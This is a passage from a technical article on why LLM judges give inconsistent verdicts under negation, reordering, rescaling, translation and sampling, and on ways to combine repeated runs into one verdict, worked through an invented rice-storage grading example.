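κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

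People passed 34.3% of the images, and InternVL3.5-8B passed 36.2% when it answered the plain questions. Two independent raters with those pass rates would agree on 0.362 × 0.343 + 0.638 × 0.657, or about 54% of images. InternVL3.5-8B and people agreed on 85.8%, which gives a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. With negated questions, agreement fell to 76.5% and κ to 0.50. This drop in κ of 0.188 was the largest among the eight judges, and VQAScore's drop of 0.013 was the smallest. VQAScore also reversed its answers most often when the question was negated, as a consistent judge should. But its consistent answers were often wrong, and it agreed with people less than most of the other judges did.

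The pass rates show whether a judge contradicted itself by answering "yes" to both versions of a question or "no" to both. Only the wording of the questions about forbidden properties changed, so an image that failed with plain questions and passed with negated ones must have received a "yes" to both versions of some question. InternVL3-8B passed 198 of the 600 images with plain questions and 281 with negated ones, so double "yes" answers let through at least 83 images that had failed with plain questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed 147 with plain questions and 88 with negated ones, so double "no" answers rejected at least 59 images that had passed with plain questions.

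Some double "no" answers are defensible. If the picture contains no bench, someone might say "no" to both questions about its material. The cases were also hard to judge, as shown by the three people giving unanimous answers on only 70% of the forbidden properties, compared with 88% of everything else. But the judges looked at the same pictures under both wordings, so difficult pictures alone can't explain why the judges' agreement with people fell.

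Elfatairy and colleagues propose a grader that finds the objects, measures such things as their position and depth, and applies a fixed rule instead of answering questions. It therefore can't affirm both halves of a negation pair. Its agreement with people was κ = 0.72, close to the best judge's. But the rule hides some uncertainty. If the measurements don't show whether a horse is in front of a computer mouse or behind it, "not in front of" passes. More than half of the negated depth requirements that passed did so for this reason.

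### "Should" and "should not"

Negation is harder to test on moral verdicts, because "he should not" isn't simply the denial of "he should". In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 dilemmas to 23 models. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In separate runs, the model must agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store." *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* reports a similar audit of 16 models, but it is by the same two researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

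Both audits also used two longer framings, such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store." These bring in the goal and add a condition, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with negation. Only the simple pair isolates the effect of "not". The average swing of 0.52 in Elkins and Chun's summary is the gap between the highest and lowest of all four framings, not just the simple pair.

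The audits count a model as endorsing the action if it agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not". On that count, the simple pair gave these results:

| Models | Audit of 16 models: "should", then "should not" | Audit of 23 models: "should", then "should not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese commercial | 37%, 21% | 31%, 27% |
| US commercial | 25%, 34% | 25%, 40% |
| Small open-weight | 24%, 77% | 29%, 80% |

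The small models disagreed with "should not" in 77% of their responses about robbery and similar acts, and with "should" in 76%. They mostly rejected both proposals, so the 77% figure does not show that they favored these acts.

Rejecting both proposals would be coherent if the models regarded the actions as optional. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* tested that explanation by having two people code 198 responses. They found only one that treated the action as permitted but not required, so the explanation accounts for almost none of the cases in which a model rejected both proposals. Of the 102 responses that the simple count treated as endorsements, 39 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those argued against it.

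Human coding changes the size and even the direction of the effect. Averaged over the 16 models, the simple count rises from about 28% with "should" to 42% with "should not". In the human coding, weighted to correct for how the sample was drawn, genuine endorsement falls from 34% to 26%. The human-coded figures are rough because so few responses were coded, but they don't support the idea that negation makes models favour the forbidden act.

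A likelier explanation is that some models apply "disagree" to the act described rather than to the statement. A model that condemns robbery may answer "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" as though the word meant "I disapprove of robbery." The response format required a decision before the reasoning, which allows such mistakes. The decision contradicted the reasoning in 32% of the small open-weight models' coded responses, compared with 3–5% for the commercial models. A program that stores only the decision would still record the wrong verdict.

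Averages over many dilemmas can also hide reversals. In the robbery case, the US models' endorsement on the simple count rose from 40% to 98%, while their overall rate rose only from 25% to 34%. In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Endorsement rose from 50% to 88% among the US models but fell from 48% to 25% among the Chinese models, so pooling the two groups would show only a modest rise.

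Using another LLM to code the responses introduces its own distortion. GPT-4o-mini matched the human codes on 81% of the responses, but it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. A checker like this records "it depends" as a definite verdict, and may then report a contradiction between that verdict and another.

### When "yes" doesn't affirm

An apparent contradiction can also come solely from the program that parses the answers. Huang and colleagues had their eight models begin some replies with "yes" or "no" and then finish the sentence, so they could interpret each of these replies in two ways. The first method used only the opening word and took "yes" to affirm whatever term the question named. The second used an LLM judge to interpret the whole sentence.

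The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Suppose a tester compares a perfectly consistent judge's answers to plain and negative questions by their opening words. If the tester misreads the opening word in 31% of the answers to negative questions, he will find contradictions in 31% of the pairs, all of them false.

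No single rule for interpreting "yes" and "no" fits every negative question. A model that disapproves of what Finn did can answer "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" with either "No, I don't agree" or "Yes, I do not agree." In English, the rule that "yes" affirms the term named in the question fitted 99% of replies to "Don't you think it was wrong?" and similar questions, but only 22% of replies to "Do you not agree?" and "Do you not oppose?" The fit also varied by language. For questions built like "Wasn't it wrong?", the rule fitted 97% of the English replies and 21% of the Chinese ones.

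Scores from the sentences were steady. Across the moral stories, scores from sentences that followed a negative question correlated at 0.94 with scores from sentences that the models wrote freely. Three stronger judge set-ups also re-read a sample of the conflicts. They agreed with the sentence over the opening word in 93–96% of cases after negative questions but only about half the time after plain questions, so part of the 3.3% was the original judge's error.

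A tester can avoid most false contradictions by asking "Is this reply unacceptable?" instead of "Isn't this reply acceptable?" She can also read the judge's whole answer rather than just its "yes" or "no", or assign a letter to each complete proposition, such as "A: The reply is acceptable" and "B: The reply is unacceptable." The same ambiguity may affect some image judging. "Is the bench non-wooden?" is fairly clear, but a "no" to "Is the backpack not above the parking meter?" could mean that the backpack is above the meter or that it isn't. Comparing reversal rates for questions about materials with those for questions about positions would show how much this ambiguity matters.

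### Changing the order

Asking a model to choose between lettered propositions avoids the problem with "yes" answers, but one proposition has to come first. In tests by Huang and colleagues, moving a proposition from first place to second raised the share of replies that chose it by about 10 percentage points on average. The effect was about 24 points for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 2 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models also favoured the proposition that contained the word used in the question, by about 16 points. Swapping the order of the propositions doesn't remove this second bias, so the tester has to vary the question's wording too.

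Position bias between two replies calls for the same kind of swap, but a single run in each order will exaggerate it. The invented judge that compares two rice replies picks the four-day reply with probability 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. A run in one order therefore disagrees with a run in the other with probability

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

Only 9 points of the 54% disagreement come from changing the order, so 54% would overstate the position bias. Even when the order stays the same, two runs give different verdicts 42% of the time with the four-day reply first and 48% of the time with it second, an average of 45%. The remaining 9 points equal (p − q)², the term that measured the difference between Anna and Ben. Here p and q are the probabilities of the same verdict under two versions of a prompt, and (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09.

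At temperature 0, the same judge would give the same verdict every time in a fixed order and would always change it after a swap, although its underlying preference is unchanged. A published rate of "verdicts changed by swapping" therefore means little unless the paper also reports the temperature and how often the verdict changes when the same order is repeated.

### Changing the scale

A judge may also give one verdict in words and another in numbers. According to *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that judges' relative preferences are often consistent while their absolute ratings vary between repeated runs and between rating scales.

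In an example from *Judge Circuits*, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the only options were similar and dissimilar. The study then looked inside five open-weight models to find where such differences arise.

A language model is made of many small components that pass numbers to one another, and researchers call each such connection an edge. The method compares two prompts of equal length that deserve different ratings, for example one with two matching sentences and one with two unrelated sentences. It scores each edge by multiplying two quantities:

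- how much the numbers that the sending component produces differ between the two prompts;
- how strongly a small change at the receiving component would move the model's expected rating.

The expected rating is Σ r × P(r), the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to both 3 and 4, the expected rating is 3.5. The expected rating can change even when the shift in probabilities is too small to change the printed number.

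A high score alone doesn't prove that an edge matters, so the researchers ran the model on one prompt and restored the highest-scoring edges to the values they had on the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. They then traced the edges behind a 1–5 rating and those behind a yes-or-no answer on the same material. The two sets overlapped in the middle and later layers, and the researchers call this shared part the Latent Evaluator. The other edges were closer to the output and differed by format. In one test of Gemma-3-12B on grammatical sentences, three of the 17 components analysed were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for yes-or-no answers.

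If this is right, the 3 and the "No" could come from the same evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that the common part gives the boy and the lake a similarity of 0.55. The rating branch might output 3 for anything between 0.4 and 0.6, while the yes-or-no branch outputs "Yes" only above 0.6. An engineer could then fix the conflict by adjusting the cut-offs, without changing how the model evaluates anything.

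The researchers also set the common part's outputs to zero. The models' ratings collapsed, while their factual knowledge mostly suffered less than when the researchers silenced an equally large random set of components. The loss of knowledge could still be large. Silencing the common part cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while silencing the random set cut it to 20%. In Gemma-3-12B, the common part did more damage than the random set on several knowledge tests, so judgment and knowledge seem harder to separate in that model. The method also recovered almost nothing for Gemma-3-12B on comparisons of chatbot replies, the task most like everyday grading. The explanation is plausible for simple judgments by small open models, but untested for the large commercial models that many evaluators use.

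### Changing the words or the language

A judge should give a reply the same verdict after translation or paraphrase if the meaning hasn't changed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested this with six judges. GPT-4o-mini wrote 300 replies to requests that involved advice in regulated fields or automated decisions, and 56 to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. Google Translate put each request and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and the judges answered yes-or-no questions about every version. The table shows how often the answers to "Is the response safe?" differed between two languages, along with Krippendorff's alpha.

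| Judge | Advice: pairs of languages that differ | Advice: α | Violence: pairs of languages that differ | Violence: α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 0.46 | 5.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | undefined | 15.4% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.0% | 0.58 | 6.2% | 0.76 |
| Command A | 1.3% | 0.09 | 5.4% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 0.51 | 2.6% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3% | 0.29 | 4.5% | 0.75 |

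The two measures can rank judges in opposite orders. On advice, Command A changed its verdict far less often than Haiku but had a much lower alpha. Command A gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so chance alone would produce nearly perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini gave a single verdict to all 300 replies in all six languages. That makes it perfectly consistent but doesn't show whether it would notice an unsafe reply. It was also judging replies it had written itself.

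Alpha can also be misleadingly low. When Command A judged whether the advice replies were refusals, its verdicts agreed across 99.89% of language pairs, but alpha was 0.00. A single differing verdict among 1,800 would produce exactly those figures. Raw disagreement is therefore the first figure to check when counting contradictions, while alpha helps show whether the judge distinguished between replies at all.

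The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the judges had been given the same English text six times. A translation can also lose a warning or weaken a firm recommendation, in which case a different verdict may be correct. Paraphrasing can change the meaning too. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini edit each advice reply in ten ways, including making the tone more formal, shortening the reply, and strengthening or weakening its endorsement. Changing the tone of "Up to four days, if you chill it soon after cooking" shouldn't affect its safety, but a shortened version that leaves out the chilling might deserve to fail.

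### Separating wording from chance

Repeating an identical question gives a baseline for how often verdicts change by chance. When Huang and colleagues collected moral judgments as free sentences, three runs of an identical plain question gave conflicting answers 2.5% of the time. This amounts to about 1.7% of pairs, because two of the three pairs disagree when three yes-or-no answers split. Changing the term named in the question, for example from "wrong" to "right", shifted the judgment by at least half the scale in 8% of comparisons, and in 27% with lettered propositions. The units differ slightly, so the ratios are only approximate, but for these models changing the wording altered the judgment several times as often as repeating the question did.

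In the moral audits, too, setting the temperature to 0 removed most of the randomness but didn't reduce how much the answers changed across the four framings. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* suggests that sampling had partly hidden the effect of framing, because occasional minority answers make a model look less extreme under each framing.

With more than two wordings, the total variance of a yes-or-no verdict splits into two parts. Let pᵢ be the chance of "acceptable" under wording i, and p̄ the average over the wordings. Then:

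p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The average on the right is the variance from exact repeats, and the other term is the variance from rewording. Suppose four wordings of the rice question give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Their average is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.21. Repeats account for 0.155 of this and rewording for 0.055, or about a quarter of the total.

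Running a prompt more times doesn't reduce the variation that comes from its wording. An engineer who ran the fourth wording 1,000 times could find that about 70% of the verdicts were "unacceptable", while any of the other three wordings would have given a clear majority for "acceptable". At temperature 0, every run would give the same verdict, and she would have no sign that it depended on her wording.

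### A test sheet for one grader

The sheet below shows how an engineer might record these tests for one judge. **All its numbers are invented.** The judge grades 100 stored replies about food safety against one written standard, with the model version and temperature fixed. The starting question is "Is this reply acceptable?", and asking it ten times about each reply gives a disagreement rate of 6%. Each change is also run ten times per reply, and the swap test uses 100 pairs of replies, for a total of 8,000 verdicts.

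The engineer first converts all answers to the same proposition, so that "no" to "unacceptable?" counts as "acceptable". For each reply, she then calculates how often the answers disagree across all 100 pairings of an original run with a changed run. She subtracts the disagreement rate between exact repeats, averaged over the two versions. The result, averaged over replies, estimates the average of (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of an "acceptable" verdict under the original and changed versions.

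| Change | Disagreement between versions | Average on exact repeats | Due to the change | Check before counting contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask "Is this reply unacceptable?" | 22% | 7% | 15 points | Could "no" to both mean "partly acceptable"? |
| List "unacceptable" before "acceptable" | 8% | 6% | 2 points | Did the program match each answer to the right option? |
| Ask for a score from 1 to 5 | 19% | 8% | 11 points | Did someone fix the pass mark before the test? |
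| Rephrase the instructions | 9% | 6% | 3 points | Do both versions state the same standard? |
| Translate the prompt and reply into German | 12% | 7% | 5 points | Did the storage time and warnings survive? |
| Swap two replies in a comparison | 26% | 10% | 16 points | Could the two replies be equally good? |

In the negation row, the 22% is made up of 18% double "no" answers and 4% double "yes" answers. If the standard allows a middle verdict, a double "no" can be consistent, so only the 4% are certain contradictions. The 15 points could come from 15 replies whose verdicts reverse completely, or from smaller shifts in probability across more replies. The engineer therefore keeps the results for each reply beside the averages. A person could review 15 reversed verdicts in an afternoon, but a shift across most of the 100 replies would mean rewriting the question.

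## Forcing one verdict from repeated runs

The engineer with the test sheet knows how often her judge changes its verdict, but she needs a single verdict to decide whether to put the rice reply into the training set. She can make the judge return the same verdict on every run, or she can collect several verdicts and combine them. Both approaches remove the visible contradiction, but different methods can produce different verdicts, and some pick one more or less at random.

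### Settings that cost nothing extra

An engineer can pin the judge to one model version, which requires no extra runs and prevents updates from changing its verdicts. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about five of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, so an unannounced upgrade could change which model is ahead. Pinning works only while the provider keeps that version available. An older Gemini model that Ayyagari had planned to test disappeared from the platform during the study.

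Setting the temperature to 0 is also free and removes most of the variation. What remains can be concentrated in a few cases. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4.1-mini still had a 50% flip rate on one question at temperature 0.

Temperature 0 can also produce the verdict that the judge would give less often with sampling, because the software picks the most likely next word at each step, not the most likely verdict. Suppose the rice judge explains its reasoning before deciding. With probability 0.4 it opens with "Four days is a long time", and then it always fails the reply. It has two other openings, each with probability 0.3, and it always passes the reply after either one. The reply therefore passes 60% of the time with sampling, but always fails at temperature 0 because the judge always starts with the most likely opening.

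Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. They compared three judges' verdicts on SummaC summaries with human labels. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of consistent and inconsistent summaries that a judge classified correctly.

| Judge | One sampled run (mean ± standard deviation) | Sampling off | Majority of three sampled runs |
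| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that repeatable verdicts trade off against accuracy. The evidence for this is weak in the comparison with a single sampled run, since switching off sampling lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation. The difference is clearer in the comparison with a vote of three sampled runs, which beat the judges without sampling by 1.4 to 3.0 points. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the vote was also more accurate than the best of the three single runs.

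Another free setting makes the judge put its verdict in a field that accepts only certain values, such as "A", "B" or "tie". In Ayyagari's main study, which used such a field, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. The form asked for the explanation before the verdict, so the judge could still reason first. In the early trial without the field, 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, but almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's were, so Gemini's rate isn't typical. Ayyagari attributes it to Gemini's very small reasoning allowance, which seems to have made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space.

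Restricting a judge's output to a fixed set of values makes its verdict easier to read but no more consistent across runs. It can also hide uncertainty, because a judge that would have written "it depends" has to choose a side. Engineers can avoid this by including "cannot decide" among the allowed values.

### Storing the first verdict

Storing verdicts saves money. A program stores the judge's first verdict on the rice reply and returns it whenever someone submits the same reply with the same prompt, so nobody sees a conflicting verdict.

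But the program keeps whichever verdict came first. If the judge passes the rice reply 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that the program will store "unacceptable" and return it from then on. With 1,000 replies like this one, about 200 stored verdicts would differ from the one the judge usually gives, and nothing in the store would show which.

The program also reuses a stored verdict only when the new input matches the stored one exactly. If a user asks a reworded question, such as "For how many days can I keep cooked rice in the fridge?", the program finds no entry, and the judge may return the opposite verdict. Each entry should also include the version of the written standard, or the program will keep returning verdicts based on a standard that the developer has replaced.

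It makes more sense to store a verdict after settling it by a better method. An operator who later withdraws the verdict can also use the store to look up what it was and where it was sent. Anyone testing the judge's repeatability has to bypass this store and any that the cloud service keeps. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each request so that every request looks new.

### Making inference independent of the batch

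An engineer who runs her own model can remove the variation that remains at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times and gets exactly the same result each time, so rounding on parallel hardware doesn't explain the variation by itself. According to a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the main reason is that the server's load keeps changing, which changes how many requests it processes together.

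The remedy is "batch-invariant" code, which adds up the numbers for one request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt originally produced 80 different texts and the new code reduced this to one. This is better evidence for the batching explanation than Ayyagari had, because changing the suspected cause made the variation disappear.

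The new code takes about 60% longer to run, 42 seconds instead of 26, according to the same summary. Later versions may be faster. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives the overhead of full determinism as about 34%, but Morph sells AI tools for editing code, so its figure is best treated as a rough guide.

A customer of a cloud service can't install this code on the provider's machines. Even on her own machines, the engineer gets a repeatable verdict only for one exact prompt, and it may still be the less likely verdict, as in the "Four days is a long time" example. Batch-invariant code is more useful combined with sampling. If she also fixes the random seed, she can sample 11 different explanations, take a vote, and get the same explanations and result the next time.

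### Using the probability instead of a random verdict

If the judge answers with a single word, the engineer can compare the probability it assigns to "acceptable" with a threshold instead of sampling a verdict. This takes one run but requires a service that returns these probabilities.

The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5. Suppose that passing a bad reply costs *a*, failing a good one costs *b*, and the reply is acceptable with probability *P*. Passing it then costs (1 − *P*)*a* on average and failing it costs *Pb*, so the engineer should pass the reply if

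*P* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If passing unsafe storage advice is nine times as bad as failing safe advice, the threshold is 0.9, and the rice reply fails at 0.8. A majority vote amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. The formula also assumes that about 80% of the replies the judge gives 0.8 are acceptable, and the engineer can check this only by testing the judge on replies with known verdicts.

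When a judge explains itself before giving a verdict, the explanation usually makes one answer almost certain. The same answer may have a probability of 0.99 after one explanation and 0.02 after another, so a single reading gives little more information than the verdict itself. The engineer can instead sample several explanations and average the probabilities. If five explanations lead to 0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.94, the average is 0.78. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier method, G-Eval, that did something similar by sampling 20 scores from GPT-4 at temperature 1 and weighting them by their probabilities.

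### Judging both orders

For a comparison between two replies, the engineer can run the judge once in each order and accept a winner only if both runs agree. This doubles the number of judge calls. The invented judge of rice replies picks the four-day reply with probability 0.7 when that reply comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Both runs therefore pick the four-day reply 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and its rival 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). They disagree the other 54% of the time.

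At temperature 0 this judge's two runs always disagree, so the position bias never decides the winner. With sampling on, the procedure is still partly random, and running all of it twice would give opposite winners about 10% of the time (2 × 0.28 × 0.18). Ayyagari's small test of swapping suggests that a judge is about equally inconsistent in both orders. Haiku's repeated verdicts differed in 2.86% of pairs of runs in one order and 2.89% in the other.

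If an engineer runs the judge more than twice, half the runs should use each order. An odd number of runs, the usual way to avoid a tie, makes an equal split impossible. If a judge always picks the first reply and the engineer runs it six times in one order and five in the other, the extra run decides the winner. Five runs in each order produce a tie, which correctly shows that the judge has no preference apart from position.

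### The arithmetic of majority votes

A majority vote costs at least two or three times as much as a single run, but it favours the verdict that the judge is more likely to give. If each independent run returns that verdict with probability *p*, its chance of winning a vote of *n* runs (with *n* odd) is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For three runs this is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because the verdict has to win all three or exactly two. At *p* = 0.86 that gives 0.636 + 0.311, or about 95%.

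| Chance of the more likely verdict on one run | It wins a vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 | Votes needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.86 | 94.7% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 7 |
| 0.70 | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% | 17 |
| 0.60 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | about 65 |
| 0.54 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 60.7% | about 420 |

The last column rises steeply because the difficulty depends on how far *p* is from 0.5. The share of votes that a verdict gets in *n* runs has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 95% chance of winning, *p* has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, which gives

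*n* ≈ 2.7*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − 0.5)².

Halving the distance from 0.5 therefore roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

Voting returns the judge's usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. If the judge gives the correct verdict on only 30% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs returns it about 8% of the time. The judge's usual verdict also depends on the prompt. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in five of the 20 judge-question pairs. Some of those differences may be due to chance on close questions.

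### Why the average number of votes is misleading

Yagubyan estimated how many votes a judge needs by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs on each question and checking how often a sample's majority verdict matched the majority of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90% and 11 runs 95%.

These figures are worse than the table suggests for *p* = 0.86, where three votes are enough for almost 95%, because hardly any question has a *p* near the average. On many questions the judge gives the same verdict every time, so extra votes change nothing, and on others it is so evenly split that a few extra votes help little. Treating each question as a choice between two verdicts and applying the voting formula to its published flip rate gives averages of about 90% for three votes and 94% for 11, close to the simulation.

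The same calculation shows that about nine-tenths of the expected failures with 11 votes come from 11 of the 58 combinations of judge and question, those with flip rates of 36% or more. An engineer who uses 11 runs because they are "95% reliable" will do ten unnecessary runs on the easy questions and still get many of the hard ones wrong.

In Yagubyan's detailed results, high-variance questions need more than 50 runs to reach 95%. The abstract misleadingly reports that the 11 runs needed for 95% rise to 15 for these questions, but 15 runs reach only 90% on them.

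The 50-run verdict isn't a reliable reference on these questions either. If the judge's true probability of giving one verdict is 0.54, a set of 50 runs will favour the other verdict about 24% of the time and split evenly about 10% of the time. Yagubyan estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions has about 14 "incorrect" outcomes when each question is run once and about five when each is run 11 times, but "incorrect" here means only that an outcome differs from the 50-run verdict.

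Yagubyan recommends a quick screening with five to ten runs, followed by 20 to 50 runs on the borderline comparisons. The screening is sensible because it identifies the questions that need attention. The follow-up helps at *p* = 0.7, where 17 votes are enough, but at *p* = 0.54 even a majority of 51 votes matches the more likely verdict only about 72% of the time. Detecting such a small preference probably isn't worth the extra runs.

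### Calling a third judge only when two disagree

*CLEV* (Consensus via Lightweight Efficient Voting; Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) reduces the number of judge calls needed for voting by using two judges for every answer and a third only when those two disagree. An earlier version of the paper, *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), used the same three models and the same kind of true-or-false test as *Reference-Guided Verdict*, with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as the regular judges and GPT-3.5-turbo as the third.

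With two possible verdicts, calling a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same result as calling all three every time, because the third can't outvote two that agree. If the first two disagree on a share *d* of the answers, the average number of calls per answer falls from 3 to 2 + *d*.

The disagreement rate reached 20.3% on TriviaQA and 44.3% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. Even in these worst cases, the scheme needs about 2.2 and 2.4 calls per answer, which is 27% and 19% fewer than three calls. It could save a larger share of the money if the third judge is more expensive than the others. The scheme still makes more than twice as many calls as using a single judge.

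The combined verdicts also had a higher κ with the majority of three human raters than any single judge's verdicts did, in all 16 combinations of four answering models and four question sets. For Llama's answers to TriviaQA, the three judges had κ values of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.55 separately and 0.68 together. But the third judge can't correct a mistake that the first two share. On FreshQA, one judge accepted an answer that dated a football team's latest game against a rival to January 2023, although the reference answer gave November 2024. If both regular judges had accepted it, the scheme would have returned "true" without consulting the third.

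An engineer can save runs from a single judge in the same way, by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. A vote of three on the rice reply takes 2.32 runs on average at *p* = 0.8, because she needs the third run only when the first two disagree. With a vote of 11, she can stop as soon as one verdict has six votes, which takes about seven runs at *p* = 0.86.

### When a tie or no verdict is correct

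A tie means that two replies are equally good, which can be wrong, whereas an abstention gives no verdict on them. If five runs favour the four-day rice reply and five favour the other, recording a tie would contradict all ten runs, but an abstention would accurately reflect the split.

A tie is the right decision when the judge's own verdicts support it. On Yagubyan's most unstable question, "tie" was the most common verdict at 44%, so neither answer won more than 44% of the runs. If the runs are sorted from "A is better" through "tie" to "B is better", the middle one is a tie, which makes "tie" a reasonable summary even without a majority. "Partly acceptable" can be the middle verdict on a single reply in the same way, but only if the written standard defines it.

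Abstention is correct when the standard doesn't settle the case. If the standard doesn't specify whether advice has to be safe for people with weak immune systems, the judge may take them into account in one run but not in another. More votes would show which reading the judge tends to choose, but a person should decide which reading is right and write it down, rather than leave that decision to the model's habits.

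Marking a question as uncertain can also be correct when the standard is clear but the judge is almost evenly split, since finding its slight preference could take hundreds of runs. Yagubyan suggests doing so when the flip rate is above 20%. With ten runs, this rule accepts a verdict only if at least eight runs return it. By chance, an almost evenly split judge with *p* = 0.54 will still pass about 12% of the time, and a fairly steady one with *p* = 0.86 will fail about 15% of the time.

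The program that receives the verdicts also has to recognise abstentions. If it treats a missing verdict as a pass, it will mark every case the grader abstained on as "acceptable". The engineer should publish how often the grader abstains, because a grader could avoid nearly all contradictions by abstaining on every difficult case.

### Deciding one borderline reply

The procedure below applies these methods to "Up to four days, if you chill it soon after cooking." The verdict counts are invented.

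1. Write down the standard and the decision rule before running the judge. The reply is acceptable if a reader can follow the advice safely. The engineer considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she will accept whichever verdict at least eight of ten runs return, and will otherwise record no verdict.

2. Look for a stored verdict on the same reply, prompt and version of the standard. She finds none.

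3. Fix the model version, restrict the verdict field and run the judge with sampling on. (For a comparison, she would use five runs in each order.) After seven runs, four verdicts are "acceptable" and three are "unacceptable". Neither can now reach eight out of ten, so she stops.

4. Estimate whether more runs would help. If the judge's true probability of passing the reply were 4/7, she would need about 130 votes to recover that preference 95% of the time. Seven runs can't even show which verdict it prefers, so she records no verdict and keeps the reply out of the training set for now.

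5. Read the explanations. The three that fail the reply object that "soon after cooking" doesn't tell the reader how soon. The four that pass it assume that the reader will chill the rice within an hour or two. The standard doesn't mention whether storage advice needs a time limit for chilling.

6. Ask the person responsible for the standard. She decides that a reader can't be expected to guess the limit, and adds a sentence requiring storage advice to state it.

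7. Run the judge again with the new standard. The first eight runs all return "unacceptable", which settles the matter under the rule, so the reply fails. If the runs had split again, the person responsible for the standard would have graded the reply herself.

8. Store the verdict with the new version of the standard, and regrade any stored replies that the added sentence affects. The four earlier passes don't contradict the new verdict, because the standard has changed.

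## Combining criteria, judges and comparisons into one verdict

Most written standards involve several questions, and the answers must be consistent with each other. If a program decides each question by a separate majority vote, the combined result can contradict itself even when every judge is consistent.

### Three consistent judges

Suppose another developer counts a reply as acceptable if and only if it is accurate and safe. Three judges grade a reply about how long cooked rice keeps: "Up to four days, if you chill it soon after cooking." Judge 1 finds nothing wrong with it. Judge 2 accepts the four days but thinks "soon" is too vague to be safe. Judge 3 thinks the correct limit is three days, but that eating the rice on the fourth would do no harm.

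| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the standard, but the majority row breaks it because it lists the reply as accurate and safe but not acceptable. No judge gave that combination of ratings. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for "accurate" and judges 1 and 3 form the majority for "safe", so only judge 1 rated the reply both accurate and safe.

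*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses the same pattern in a court. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges voting directly on liability can clear him, even though he would lose if they voted on each of the two issues and applied the law to the results.

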